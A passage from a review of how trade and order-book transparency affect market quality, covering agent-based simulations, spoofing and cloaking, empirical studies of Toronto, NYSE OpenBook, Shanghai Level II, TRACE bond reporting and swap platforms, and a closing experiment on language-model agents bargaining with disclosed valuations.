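Doubling the spread from 0.10 to 0.20 moves money to the market maker and leaves the total gain unchanged. Doubling it again to 0.40 prevents the trade, so the whole gain is lost. A score that counts only the market maker's profit ranks the 0.20 spread first. The sum of marked-to-market profits is zero at all three spreads, so it cannot show that 0.40 is worse than the others.

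A better test of late trade reports might give each background trader private values and let it refuse a bad price. A researcher could then measure how many worthwhile trades the wider spreads prevent. Most background traders in the 2023 experiment trade at random. They have no private reason to trade, and they never learn to trade less when wide spreads make trading expensive. This probably makes delay look better for the learners than it would in a market where customers can stay away.

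### Lessons from later simulations

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment, but later studies examine some of its assumptions. Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025) extended ABIDES to several learners in *ABIDES-MARL*. They explain that the existing learning interface supports only one because it pauses the simulation for each learner separately. With two learners, the second might see the market after the first one's order has changed it, and so react to an action it should not yet know about. Their version pauses once and records what every learner sees before any of them acts.

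Dwarakanath and colleagues do not explain how they coordinated their two learners. A leak of this kind could give one learner an unintended advantage in an experiment about who sees what and when. But such a leak would probably be present at every delay, so it alone would not explain why profits changed as the delay grew.

Stable rewards during training also do not prove that the traders have reached an equilibrium. The training method makes small adjustments and may miss a larger change that would increase a trader's reward, or one that matters only in situations the traders rarely encounter. One of the traders in Cheridito and colleagues' simulation had to buy 1,000 shares in 20 steps, in a market that opened well below the share's true value. After training together with the others, it paid on average 101% more than the opening price. Buying the same amount at every step against the same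 opponents would have cost it only 74% more than the opening price, so the traders had not reached an equilibrium.

In another of their experiments, the result depended on which strategies the learners could choose. When an informed trader and the market makers had to follow simple linear rules, prices moved gradually towards the share's true value, as theory predicts. When 20 market makers and the informed trader could use more flexible rules, prices often did not settle there, and the informed trader could push them towards the lowest price the simulation allowed. The effects of transparency might also change if market makers could, for instance, move their buying and selling prices separately.

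The market maker's steady losses from transparency may also be specific to the 2023 market. In *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026) trained several competing market makers in a different simulator and varied the share of customers' orders that were informed, meaning that they responded to the stock's true value. Informed orders harmed market makers most when few orders were informed. As the share rose, market makers' profits tended to rise, though not at every step.

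They suggest this is because informed orders have two effects. Informed customers buy when the price is too low and sell when it is too high, so each order costs the market maker money. But together, their orders also reveal the true value, which lets market makers correct their prices. Suppose a share is so underpriced that informed customers buy twice as often as usual and sell half as often. Under the study's formula for order flow, if 10% of customers are informed, there are 1.16 purchases for every sale, which is hard to distinguish from chance. If all of them are informed, there are four purchases for every sale, and market makers soon notice.

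This result does not contradict the 2023 one, because the share of informed customers and the reporting delay are different variables. It shows that more information in a market does not necessarily hurt market makers, and that the effect can change direction as the share of informed customers grows. An experiment that tests only a few settings could miss that change.

Market size could also matter. The 2023 market maker placed 780 orders a day in a market with 24 background traders. *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* kept its experimental traders' share of all order activity between 0.1% and 5% so that they would not dominate the market. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 120 background traders of three types, plus 50 investors who traded only with the market makers. In a small market, the learners' own orders make up much of what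 they observe, and a change in their behaviour can move the spread more than it would on a busy exchange.

Dwarakanath and colleagues did not fit their simulator to any particular market. minABIDES, Byrd's 2025 successor to ABIDES, replays every order that a stock received on Nasdaq on a past day, while simulated traders add their own. This would give the two learners a more realistic market. But the people who placed the historical orders saw trade reports with that day's delay, and their recorded orders cannot change when a researcher makes the reports five hours late.

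## Simulated exchanges that hide part of the order book

In the ABIDES experiment, trade reports arrived late, but every trader could see the orders waiting to be filled. An exchange can also hide some or all of those orders, which reduces pre-trade transparency. Simulations give conflicting results on whether this helps, partly because some researchers measure the spread and others measure how much the traders gain from trading.

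### What waiting orders reveal

A market order trades at once at the best price available. A limit order names a price and waits in the order book if nobody accepts it. Suppose the book contains these limit orders:

| Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|
| 600 shares at 10.00 | 100 shares at 10.02 |
| 400 shares at 9.99 | 100 shares at 10.05 |

Someone who wants to buy 150 shares immediately can see that 100 will cost 10.02 each and the other 50 will cost 10.05 each. The book also shows that buyers want five times as many shares as sellers are offering, which suggests that the price may rise.

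Displaying the order to buy 600 shares informs other traders but puts the buyer at risk. Another buyer can offer 10.01 and get ahead, and sellers can raise their prices. If bad news arrives, faster traders can sell at 10.00 before the buyer withdraws the order. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) describes this dilemma for large investors, who need to find trading partners but may get worse prices if they reveal what they want.

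Many exchanges therefore allow iceberg orders, which display only part of their size at a time. *The Impact of Reduced Pre-Trade Transparency Regimes on Market Quality* (Kovaleva and Iori, 2015) gives the example of a seller with 10,000 shares at £25 whose broker sends them to the exchange in pieces of 1,000. A buyer who wants 2,500 shares at once gets 1,000 at £25 and pays the next seller £26 for the rest. If the exchange holds the whole order as an iceberg, the buyer gets all 2,500 shares at £25 and saves £1,500, and the seller sells faster. But each newly displayed piece goes to the back of the queue at its price, which is a disadvantage for the seller.

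Iceberg orders are common. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) cites an estimate that they made up more than 25% of the volume in a major US stock-index future on one day in June 2019.

### Traders who react to the imbalance

Kovaleva and Iori simulated 5,000 traders with different amounts of cash and shares. At each step, one trader predicts the future price from the share's fundamental value, the imbalance between visible buy and sell orders, and a random factor. The trader then works out the range of prices at which it would buy or sell, given its dislike of risk, and picks a price in that range at random. If an order already in the book matches that price, the trade happens immediately. Otherwise the new order waits in the book.

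The simulations covered five levels of visibility, with 100 runs of 500 trading days for each. Two of the levels allowed iceberg orders, which display only part of their size. In one, traders followed a simple rule and displayed about as many shares as the average visible order. In the other, they followed an adaptive rule and hid more when many shares were ahead of them in the queue and few market orders were arriving.

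| What traders see | Visible share of waiting orders | Spread, in £ | Shares traded, in thousands | Price volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 100% | 1.06 | 739 | 11.4 |
| The five best orders on each side | 12% | 1.04 | 743 | 10.8 |
| Icebergs, simple rule | 57% | 0.79 | 832 | 8.7 |
| Icebergs, adaptive rule | 59% | 0.87 | 864 | 9.2 |
| No orders | 0% | 0.72 | 861 | 2.1 |

When traders saw all orders, the spread was 48% wider and they traded about 14% less than when they saw none. Iceberg orders, which show only part of their size, brought most of the benefits of hiding the whole book. Showing only the five best orders on each side brought almost none, although it hid far more of the book than iceberg orders did.

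Full visibility raised trading costs because traders reacted to imbalances between buyers and sellers. When the book shows more buyers than sellers, traders expect the price to rise. Buyers become more likely to accept the sellers' prices at once, which uses up the cheapest sell orders, while sellers become more likely to place limit orders at higher prices and wait. The lowest selling price therefore moves away from the highest buying price. Gaps also open up between order prices, so a large market order moves the price further. Buying ten more shares raised the price by about 16 pence when the whole book was visible, but only 3 or 4 pence with iceberg orders.

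Iceberg orders make the imbalance between buy and sell orders look smaller. Visible buy orders exceeded visible sell orders by an average of 196 shares in the fully visible market, but by only about 70 to 90 shares with icebergs. When traders saw only the five best orders on each side, the average imbalance was even smaller, but the visible orders totaled only about 93 shares. A market order for 24 shares, the average size in the fully visible market, would remove about a quarter of them. The visible imbalance therefore probably swung more from moment to moment, which would explain why hiding the rest of the book helped so little.

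The results for price discovery, meaning how well prices reflect what a share is worth, are mixed. The average price was closest to £200 in the fully visible market, at £199.76, compared with £200.44 and £200.62 with icebergs. But prices varied less around their average with icebergs, and by far the least when traders saw no orders. Kovaleva and Iori nevertheless prefer icebergs, partly because buy and sell orders were better balanced with them and large orders moved the price less.

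Another test varied how much of the hidden volume traders could detect. The spread was £1.28 when they detected all of it, fell to £1.03 when they missed a fifth, and stayed between £1.00 and £1.11 as they missed more. Trading volume hardly changed in these runs, which were much shorter than the others.

Transparency has little chance to help in this model. All traders know the fundamental value, so they can't learn anything about it from the book. They also follow fixed rules, so they keep reacting to the imbalance even if this costs them money. The results show how a visible book can do harm when traders overreact to it, but not whether traders who could choose their strategies would overreact.

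### Measuring the gains from trade

In *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018), simulated traders choose whether to learn from the order book. A longer version, *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), gives more detailed results.

Their traders have private values, like those in Byrd's example. If a share's final market value is r, its price is p, and it is worth an extra b to the buyer and s to the seller, then

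```
buyer's gain   =  r + b − p
seller's gain  =  p − r − s
total          =  b − s
```

The price and the market value cancel out, so the total is highest when the shares end up with the traders who value them most. For 28 traders, the highest possible total averages 18,389.

The researchers divided the strategies into two families. "Zero-intelligence" traders set prices from their own estimates and do not learn from past orders, though they may accept a visible offer. "Belief-learning" traders use recent orders to estimate the chance that someone will accept a given price. They then choose the price with the highest expected gain. For example, suppose a share is worth 105 to a buyer:

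| Buyer's offer | Estimated chance of a trade | Expected gain | Chance after misleading buy orders | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 40% | 1.6 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 102 | 70% | 2.1 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 103 | 80% | 1.6 | 75% | 1.5 |

The buyer normally offers 102. But if the book seems to show many other buyers who can't find a seller, the buyer expects low offers to fail and offers 103 instead.

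Spoofing is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. It is illegal in the United States but hard to prove, because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 95% of Nasdaq limit orders were cancelled.

The researchers used the empirical game-theoretic analysis described earlier to find out which strategies traders would choose, with thousands of simulated runs for each combination of strategies. They began with a small set of strategies, found an equilibrium among them, and checked whether a trader could gain by switching to a strategy outside that set. If so, they added that strategy and repeated the process. To keep the number of combinations manageable, they approximated the market by a game with only a few players.

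Without spoofing, most of the markets had equilibria in which some or all traders learned from the order book (belief learning), and this usually raised welfare. In one market, 28 traders achieved about 99% of the possible gains when they could use belief learning and 92% when they could not. The book helps because each trader sees the share's value with some error, and other traders' orders contain information about what they have seen. But in one market with 65 traders and very inaccurate private estimates, total gains were slightly higher when nobody could use belief learning.

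### Hiding the best prices from everyone

Wang and colleagues proposed a "cloaking" rule that hides a fixed number of the best price levels on each side of the book. Suppose the best buying prices are 100 and 99 and the best selling prices are 101 and 102. If the exchange hides one level, traders see only 99 and 102. A buyer who accepts 102 will pay 101, because the exchange still matches incoming orders with hidden ones.

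Misleading orders are most effective near the best prices, but those at the best price risk being filled. Hiding the best prices makes such orders harder to place. But honest traders also lose information, or receive it only once a hidden order becomes visible.

The researchers tested this rule with 64 ordinary traders and one trader who sought only profit and could choose whether to spoof. This table shows the ordinary traders' total gains in equilibrium, using the midpoints of the published confidence intervals. A range means there was more than one equilibrium.

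| Changes in share value | No spoofing, nothing hidden | Spoofing possible, nothing hidden | One level hidden | Two levels hidden | Four levels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 42,225 | 41,793 | 41,948 | 41,894 | 41,664–41,672 |
| Medium | 42,089 | 41,753–41,777 | 41,890–42,033 | 41,823 | 38,917–41,769 |
| Large | 41,700–41,869 | 41,710 | 41,192–41,593 | 41,211 | 39,680–39,681 |

Spoofing is also possible in the last three columns. Hiding one level was best for the ordinary traders when changes in the share's value were small or medium. It stopped spoofing entirely with small changes, and in three of the four equilibria with medium changes. In the fourth, the profit-seeker still spoofed 71% of the time.

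When the asset's value changed a lot, hiding any part of the order book did harm. By the time a hidden order became visible, it could be out of date and even misleading. With four levels hidden, no traders used belief learning, and traders' gains were about 5% lower than with a fully visible book. This also stopped the spoofing, because there were no belief learners to mislead, but hiding the orders did much more harm than the spoofing had.

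The benefits in the other markets were small. Hiding one level raised the ordinary traders' gains by 0.4% when value changes were small and by 0.3% to 0.7% when they were medium. Differences this small could partly come from the approximations used to find the equilibria.

The benefit of hiding nearly disappears if the total includes the spoofer's profits. With small value changes, the total for all 65 traders was 42,621 without spoofing or hiding, 42,316 with spoofing and a visible book, and 42,325 with one level hidden. Hiding moved money from the spoofer to the ordinary traders, but the loss of information reduced the total by about as much as spoofing had. A regulator might reasonably ignore a spoofer's profits, but the case for hiding then depends on who should gain rather than on a larger total.

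Spoofers could look for the hidden prices by placing test orders. This could sometimes earn them more, but only with repeated attempts, which could lead to unwanted trades and make the spoofers easier to catch. Wang and colleagues concluded that the effort and risk outweighed the gains.

The 2021 version also tested a defence that leaves the book fully visible, in which belief-learning traders could ignore orders at one price level when making their estimates. With this option, spoofing no longer significantly reduced the ordinary traders' gains. An exchange may therefore not need to hide information if traders can learn which orders to ignore.

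### Why a narrow spread is not enough

Kovaleva and Iori assume that a narrower spread is better and do not calculate the traders' welfare. In Byrd's example, however, a wider spread lowered the total gain only when it prevented a worthwhile trade. The visible spread is also an unreliable measure under the cloaking rule. In the example above, hiding one level widens it from 1 to 3 without changing the prices at which people can trade.

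The spread also measures the cost of trading only the first few shares. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) studied large orders on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. The spread was slightly wider around visible orders than around hidden ones, but the cost of a $10,000 trade fell around both.

The spread also leaves out the time traders spend watching the book. Suppose a share is worth 10.30 to a buyer and 9.70 to a seller, so a trade creates a gain of 0.60. If each spends time worth 0.15 waiting for a good moment, only 0.30 of the gain is left, however narrow the spread. Aldridge (2026), in *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, argues that a visible book encourages this waste. Traders who see few waiting orders may delay, hoping for better conditions, while those who see a long queue may rush to join it. If the book is hidden, traders can't react to the length of the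 queue, and impatient ones can still use market orders.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) compares visible and hidden order books with batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a fixed period and fills them together at one price. In a simulation with 20,000 traders, welfare was 17% higher with a hidden book than with a visible one, and 52% higher with a visible book than with batch auctions. Batch auctions did worst partly because they force even the most impatient traders to wait.

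This advantage of hidden books is much larger than the one Wang and colleagues found, and it does not depend on spoofing. The traders in their model return to the market at random times and lose nothing by waiting, so the model cannot include the waste Aldridge describes. Aldridge's result holds only when orders arrive at a moderate rate and traders' valuations do not differ too much. If few orders arrive, impatient traders may wait too long in a hidden market. If valuations differ widely, traders who can't see the book may choose such poor prices that many stay away.

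Hidden orders may also benefit some traders at the expense of others. In *Dark Pool Trading Strategies, Market Quality and Welfare*, Buti, Rindi and Werner model what happens when a dark pool, a trading venue with a hidden order book, begins competing with a visible exchange. Large institutions always benefit from access to the dark pool. Small investors benefit if many orders are waiting on the visible exchange, but lose if there are few.

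Dark pools also rely on visible exchanges for reference prices, so Aldridge sees a case for requiring a minimum share of trading to take place on those exchanges. In an early simulation by Weber (1993), *Transparency and Bypass in Electronic Financial Markets*, dealers outside an exchange also copied its published prices, and they took up to 20% of the trading. Some trading costs fell, but some investor orders became less likely to be filled.

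## What happened when real markets disclosed more

Simulations give conflicting results on whether traders should see the order book, and real exchanges have tried both showing and hiding it. When an exchange changes what it publishes but keeps its other rules, researchers can treat this as a natural experiment and compare trading before and after. They can also subtract the change in trading over the same period in a similar market whose rules stayed the same. If the spread narrows by 3 cents where trades become public and by 1 cent where they don't, the estimated effect is a narrowing of 2 cents. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two markets would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

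### Toronto and New York open their order books

On 12 April 1990, the Toronto Stock Exchange began showing the public its waiting orders in real time. Until then, only one designated trader could see the orders for each of the busier stocks, which traded on the exchange floor. For the less active stocks, which traded on the exchange's computer system, CATS, all exchange members could see the orders, but the public could not.

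*Should Securities Markets Be Transparent?* (Madhavan, Porter and Weaver, 2010) reports that trading costs rose after the change, even controlling for trading volume, volatility and share prices. The rise in costs was associated with a fall in share values.

They attribute the higher costs to the risk, described earlier, that others will accept a waiting order before its owner can react to news. A visible book helps other traders pick the best moment to do so, and the people who placed the orders lose whatever those traders gain. Those people then become less willing to place orders, or ask for better prices, so the spread widens. Kovaleva and Iori's simulation also had its widest spread when the whole book was visible, though for a different reason.

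The exchange revealed orders up to four price steps from the best prices, or 50 cents in each direction. In *Discussion*, a published comment on the study, White (2010) considers its conclusion reasonable but doubts that disclosure was the only cause. The study compared February and March with May and June, when Canada was close to a recession and the shares of large and small companies performed very differently. The CATS stocks were a poor control group because they were mostly shares in smaller companies, and large orders affected their prices differently. White also mentions the Gulf War, but Iraq didn't invade Kuwait until August, after the test period.

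On 24 January 2002, the New York Stock Exchange launched OpenBook, a paid service that showed outsiders the total number of shares waiting to be bought or sold at every price, updated every 10 seconds. Previously, they had seen only the best buying and selling prices. OpenBook started with about 2,700 subscribers and had about 6,000 four months later.

Boehmer, Saar and Yu (2003), in *Lifting the Veil*, compared trading in 400 stocks during two weeks of January, before the launch, and two weeks of each of the next four months. They measured trading costs by the effective spread, which they define as the distance between the price of a trade and the mid-price at that moment. Costs rose slightly in February, mainly for the busiest stocks, and then fell. By May, the median change was a fall of 0.45 cents a share, or about $4.50 on an order for 1,000 shares. Prices also became somewhat more efficient,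 with fewer temporary swings.

By May, the typical limit order was 13% smaller than in January, and traders who cancelled an order did so 17% sooner. Both changes reduce the risk that hurt people with waiting orders in Toronto. They may be one reason the results differed, but Madhavan and colleagues had no data on individual orders, so nobody can check whether Toronto's traders protected themselves in the same way.

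The New York evidence lacks a control group because OpenBook covered every stock on the exchange from the first day. The growing fall in trading costs from March to May could reflect traders learning to use the service, or it could be part of a general decline. Boehmer and colleagues controlled for volume, volatility and share prices, which made the fall larger, but these controls cannot rule out a general decline. One of the researchers worked in the exchange's research division.

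The study also reports that share prices rose by up to 8.4% more than the market index would predict, and attributes the extra rise to cheaper trading. For a share at the sample's average price of $30, that is a gain of about $2.50, hundreds of times the saving on a single trade. Stocks whose trading costs fell most also gained most, but the study measured those costs as a percentage of the share price. A higher share price lowers that percentage even if the cost in cents stays the same, so the link is partly automatic.

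Island, an American trading platform, did the reverse when it stopped displaying its order book for three heavily traded funds after a regulator took enforcement action. *Island Goes Dark* reports that spreads widened on Island and narrowed on other platforms, overall trading costs rose, and prices adjusted more slowly. But much of the trading moved to other platforms, so costs may have risen because the market was split rather than because the orders were hidden. If every platform had hidden its book, traders would have had less reason to move.

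### Shanghai sells more detail to subscribers

Most rule changes let researchers compare only two levels of transparency. In Shanghai, the number of traders with access to the extra data rose gradually from zero to more than 300,000, so *Subscribing to Transparency* (He, Nielsson and colleagues, 2013) could study the levels in between.

In August 2006, the Shanghai Stock Exchange began supplying a data package called Level II through software that cost about $200 a year. Subscribers saw the ten best prices on each side of the order book instead of five, and the sizes of the first 50 orders at the best prices. They also saw every trade, in updates that arrived every three seconds instead of every six. Level II increased both pre-trade and post-trade transparency, so the study cannot separate their effects.

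China's other main exchange, in Shenzhen, did not change its rules and served as the control group. Before September 2000, the authorities had assigned companies to one exchange or the other without a systematic rule. The sample used by He and colleagues included only companies listed before that date and based outside Shanghai and Shenzhen. The two exchanges had statistically similar trends in this sample before Level II.

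Over the next three years, turnover (the share of a company's stock that changes hands each day) was 8.5% higher in Shanghai than it would otherwise have been, and spreads were 6.5% wider. In the first six months there were about 10% fewer trades, but the average trade was 17% larger. He and colleagues suggest that large investors stopped splitting their orders into small pieces because subscribers could now recognise the pattern.

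The effect on spreads depended on how many people already had access:

| Number of subscribers | Average effect on the spread, in percentage points | Effect of 100,000 more subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 | +0.019 | +0.015 |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | +0.022 | −0.002 |
| More than 200,000 | +0.016 | −0.017 |

New subscribers to Level II widened the spread in the early period, made little difference in the middle one, and narrowed it in the last, though it stayed wider than before Level II. The effect of additional subscribers differed between the three periods by a statistically significant amount, but the differences in the average spread could be due to chance. Costs in New York also rose at first and then fell as OpenBook gained subscribers, although the initial rise disappeared once Boehmer and colleagues added their controls.

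This pattern could help explain why studies of single rule changes disagree, since each market starts from a different level of transparency. But the number of subscribers grew over time, so the estimates may also reflect other changes that affected the two exchanges differently. The middle stage roughly coincided with the Chinese stock market's boom and crash of 2007 and 2008, and with the sale of another data product for Shanghai stocks. He and colleagues found that excluding those two years did not change the average effects in the first and last stages, but the exclusion also removed the entire middle stage.

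The timing of the rise in turnover is also unclear. Daily turnover was 0.105 percentage points higher in the first six months of Level II than in the six months before it. The estimated rise for the stage with up to 100,000 subscribers, which covers roughly the same months, is only 0.021 points, because that estimate uses a comparison period going back to 2004.

Theories of unequal access, such as Cespa and Foucault's, compare investors who have the data with investors who don't. The Shanghai study measured spreads and turnover for the whole market, so it cannot show whether subscribers to the data gained at other investors' expense.

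### Publishing the price of every bond trade

Companies borrow money by selling bonds, which investors trade mostly through dealers instead of on an exchange. Before July 2002, American investors had to ask dealers for quotes or consult a service that estimated prices to find out what a corporate bond was worth. Then the dealers' regulator, now called FINRA, began publishing the price and size of completed trades through a system named TRACE.

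Dealers warned that publication would discourage trading in risky and rarely traded bonds, so FINRA began with the largest and safest ones and added others in stages until February 2005. At first, dealers had 75 minutes to report a trade. The limit fell to 15 minutes by July 2005, and from January 2006 FINRA published all trades immediately.

FINRA also collected trade reports that it did not yet publish, and it later gave these to researchers. Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013) used them in *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* to compare bonds whose trades had just become public with bonds whose status had not changed. The comparison covered the 90 days before and after each stage except the first, for which there were no earlier reports.

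The table combines their 2013 results for price dispersion with results from their 2019 revision. Price dispersion is how much a bond's price varies within a day. In a round trip, a dealer buys and sells the same quantity of a bond within seven days, and the cost is the difference between what the dealer pays and what it receives.

| Bonds | Trades public from | Cost of a round trip | Price dispersion | Number of trades | Volume |
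|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, highly rated | March 2003 | −17.7% | −7.3% | −2.2%* | −7.0% |
| Most other investment-grade | October 2004 | No clear change | −6.5% | −6.9%* | −9.2%* |
| Mostly high-yield (low-rated) | February 2005 | −22.9% | −24.7% | −71.1% | +14.4%* |
| All three groups | | −18.5% | −8.5% | −11.7% | −5.4%* |

\* Could be due to chance.

The fall in costs is convincing because it remained when the researchers changed the control group and the length of the comparison. The fall in price dispersion supports the same conclusion. When nobody can see other trades, one customer may pay 101 for a bond that another buys for 99 on the same afternoon. Published prices make it harder for a dealer to charge customers such different prices.

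The estimated 71% fall in the number of high-yield trades is much less certain. These bonds averaged 0.332 trades a day before publication and 0.315 after, a fall of only 5%. The rest of the estimate comes from the control group, where trading did better over the same period. That group included the bonds from the first stage, which traded nearly 50 times as often. Without them, the estimated effect on high-yield bonds is close to zero.

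The conclusion about volume changed between versions of the paper. In 2013, Asquith and colleagues reported that trading volume in the high-yield group, relative to the size of each bond issue, fell by 41.3%, and concluded that transparency might harm some investors by reducing trade. In the 2019 version, the same measure rose by 1.6%, which could be due to chance. The evidence that TRACE reduced trading volume is therefore weak, but trading did not grow either, although regulators had expected it to.

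Studies of the first stage reached different conclusions about trading costs. *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, by Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, reports that costs fell by about 50% for bonds whose trades became public and by 20% for other bonds. Asquith and colleagues also examined trades by insurance companies, using their own method, and found no evidence that the first stage lowered costs.

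The 20% fall matters for the later stages too. If published prices also help investors judge similar bonds, publication lowers costs in the control group, and subtracting that fall understates the benefit of publication.

### Publishing large trades late

Suppose a fund wants to sell $10 million of a rarely traded bond, and a dealer hopes to buy it at 98 and resell it in pieces at 98.50. If the trade is made public immediately, other investors will know that the dealer paid 98 and has a lot to sell, so they may offer only 98.10. A dealer who expects this will offer the fund less or refuse to trade. The fund would prefer that the trade be published later, but until then other investors lack a recent price.

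Regulators have often compromised by publishing small trades quickly and large ones late or without their exact size. When TRACE reached high-yield bonds in February 2005, it used both methods:

- For bonds that traded less than once a day on average, FINRA published trades above $1 million two business days late if the bond was rated BB, and four business days late if its rating was B or lower. It ended these delays on 9 January 2006.
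- For high-yield trades above $1 million and investment-grade trades above $5 million, it published only the fact that the trade was above the limit. This rule still applied in 2018, when FINRA released the exact sizes after six months.

The European Union's rules for publishing bond trades, which took effect on 3 January 2018, were modelled on TRACE.

There is little evidence on whether the delays helped. If traders had valued them highly, they might have combined small trades into larger ones to qualify. Average trade size in the high-yield group did rise by 4.3%, but Asquith and colleagues found that this was because small trades became rarer, while the number of large trades did not increase. Publication with the delays in place reduced costs for both large and small high-yield trades, but the study did not test immediate publication.

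He and colleagues also cite three studies from the 1990s in which changes to publication rules, such as the timing of trade reports, did not improve liquidity. Dwarakanath and colleagues' simulation does not test the argument for delaying only large trades, because it delayed all trade reports equally and the learners' orders were all the same size.

### Moving swaps onto trading platforms

In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments, typically one at a fixed rate and the other at a rate that changes with the market. Companies and banks use swaps to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wanted to make it easier for anyone trading these contracts to find the best available price, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Dodd-Frank Trade Mandate* (2016) explains. The United States introduced rules in 2013 and 2014 that required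 US traders to use approved platforms for certain swaps. These platforms must offer an order book and a way to ask several dealers for quotes at once.

In *Centralized Trading, Transparency and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity*, Benos, Payne and Vasios (2018) used transaction records to compare the swaps most affected by the requirement with a control group. Liquidity measures improved by 12% to 19% more for the affected swaps, mainly because dealers competed harder. Benos and colleagues also reported in an earlier version of the study that trading activity increased.

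The rule changed where people traded as well as what they could see, so the improvement can't be attributed to transparency alone. A platform that makes it easy to ask five dealers for a price would increase competition even if nobody else could see the quotes. The rule also led dealers to move some of their euro swap trading with one another from the United States to Europe. Data on American trades alone could therefore make a change in who trades there look like a change in how well the market works.

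### Who gained from the changes

Cheaper trading helps customers, but much of what they save comes out of dealers' income. Asquith and colleagues estimate that TRACE saved about $600 million a year in trading costs and reduced dealers' revenue by about $700 million. Both figures are rough because they extend results from 90-day periods and round trips to the whole market, but they suggest that most of the gain was a transfer from dealers to customers. Such a transfer would raise a welfare score that counts only customers but hardly change one that adds up everyone's money.

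*Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* reports that employment and pay also fell at bond dealers, which moved some of their business into loans and other products. Similarly, the market maker in Dwarakanath and colleagues' simulation earned less when trade reports arrived sooner.

Some of the benefit went to the companies that issued the bonds, which don't appear in the trading records. *Secondary Market Transparency and Corporate Bond Issuing Costs* (Brugler, Comerton-Forde and Martin, 2022) found that TRACE reduced the extra interest companies paid when they issued bonds by 0.14 percentage points, from an average of 1.44. This raised the price of a new bond by 1.1%, so a company that sold $100 million of bonds would receive about $1.1 million more. Investors may have accepted the lower interest because they expected to pay less in trading costs when they resold the bonds.

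Publishing trades may also have made bond prices less informative. Investors demand more extra interest on bonds that seem riskier, so the extra interest should help predict which companies will default. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market making* (2021) reports that the extra interest predicted defaults over the next two years significantly less well when trades were public. One possible reason is that investors do less research on companies when others can quickly learn from their trades, because they earn less from it.

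*Market for information and identity disclosure in an experimental automated market* (Perotti and Rindi, 2003) supports this explanation, although its laboratory experiment disclosed traders' identities instead of past trades. Students could pay for a hint about an asset's value before trading it. On average, 65% of them bought the hint when trading was anonymous and 54% when everyone could see who was trading and who had bought it. In the transparent market, other students responded faster to orders from those who had bought the hint, which left less profit for those who had paid.

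Perotti and Rindi point out that data from real markets cannot control for traders' profits or strategies. Trading records also leave out why people trade and who decided not to. Nearly all of the estimated fall in the number of high-yield bond trades came from trades below $100,000, the size typical of private investors. We cannot tell from the number of trades alone what was lost. These investors may have given up purchases that would have suited them, a loss that lower costs on the remaining trades do not measure. But the missing trades may also have been mostly dealers passing bonds to one another, in which case hardly any benefit was lost.

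## Language-model agents told each other's valuations

In an experiment with language-model agents, the researchers decide what each good is worth to each agent, so they can compare the gains the agents achieve with the largest gains possible. Records of real trades don't allow this comparison because they don't include what people would have gained from trades that never happened. Erdogan and colleagues ran such an experiment with ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and varied how much the agents knew about one another's valuations.

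An agent that knows another agent's valuation can use it to find a trade that benefits both, which adds to the group's gains. It can also use the valuation to work out how much it can demand before the other refuses. This moves gains from one agent to the other, and both lose them if the trade falls through.

### Three markets and three levels of disclosure

Agents always knew their own valuations. At the lowest level of disclosure they knew nothing about anyone else's, and at the highest they knew them all exactly. The level in between depended on the market:

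| | Exchange of goods | Bargaining over one item | Double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Two | One buyer, one seller | Three buyers, three sellers |
| Communication | Up to eight messages | Two, four or six messages | None |
| Partial disclosure | Which good the other agent prefers | That some price would benefit both | The ranking of buyers' values and, separately, of sellers' costs |
| Different markets | 90 | 15, each with either side starting | 30 |

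An agent with the exact valuations could work out the partial information, so the three levels are ordered by transparency in Blackwell's sense. In the main experiments, all agents in a market were copies of the same model.

For exchange and auctions, the welfare score is the agents' total gains as a percentage of the maximum. Erdogan and colleagues also scored the best opportunity the agents identified, such as the best trade either of them proposed. If the agents identify a trade worth 95% of the maximum but achieve only 70%, they lose 25 percentage points after finding the better trade.

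### Three apples for one pear

In one of the 90 exchange markets, with fruit added here for illustration, agent A has three apples and one pear, and values an apple at 5 and a pear at 95. Agent B has one apple and three pears, and values an apple at 55 and a pear at 45.

| A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 apples | 3 pears | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| 3 apples | 2 pears | 175 | 75 | 250 |
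| 3 apples | 1 pear | 80 | 120 | 200 |

If the agents know only that A prefers pears and B prefers apples, they can see that swapping three for three benefits both. This is also the best trade for the group, so knowing the exact values can't help them find a better one. But it lets B see that A would still gain from giving three apples for one pear. If B insists on this trade and A accepts, B gains four times as much as from the even swap, and their combined gain falls by a third.

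Telling GPT-6 Sol agents each other's exact values lowered their total gains from 98% of the maximum to 91%. The loss was larger in markets like this one, where B had more opportunity than A to gain at the group's expense. As a share of the maximum, B's gain there rose by 11.1 percentage points and A's fell by 22.5. Agents made an average of 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that raised their own gain but lowered the total, up from 0.63.

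Claude Sonnet 5's agents achieved 72% of the possible total gains when they knew only the rankings and 86% when they knew the exact values. Both agents gained, regardless of which had more opportunity to exploit the other. They had much more room to improve than GPT-6 Sol's agents. Greedy counteroffers also do no harm if the other agent rejects them and the two still reach a good trade. GPT-6 Luna's agents made more of these counteroffers when they knew the exact values, yet their total gains rose.

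### When finding the trade is the hard part

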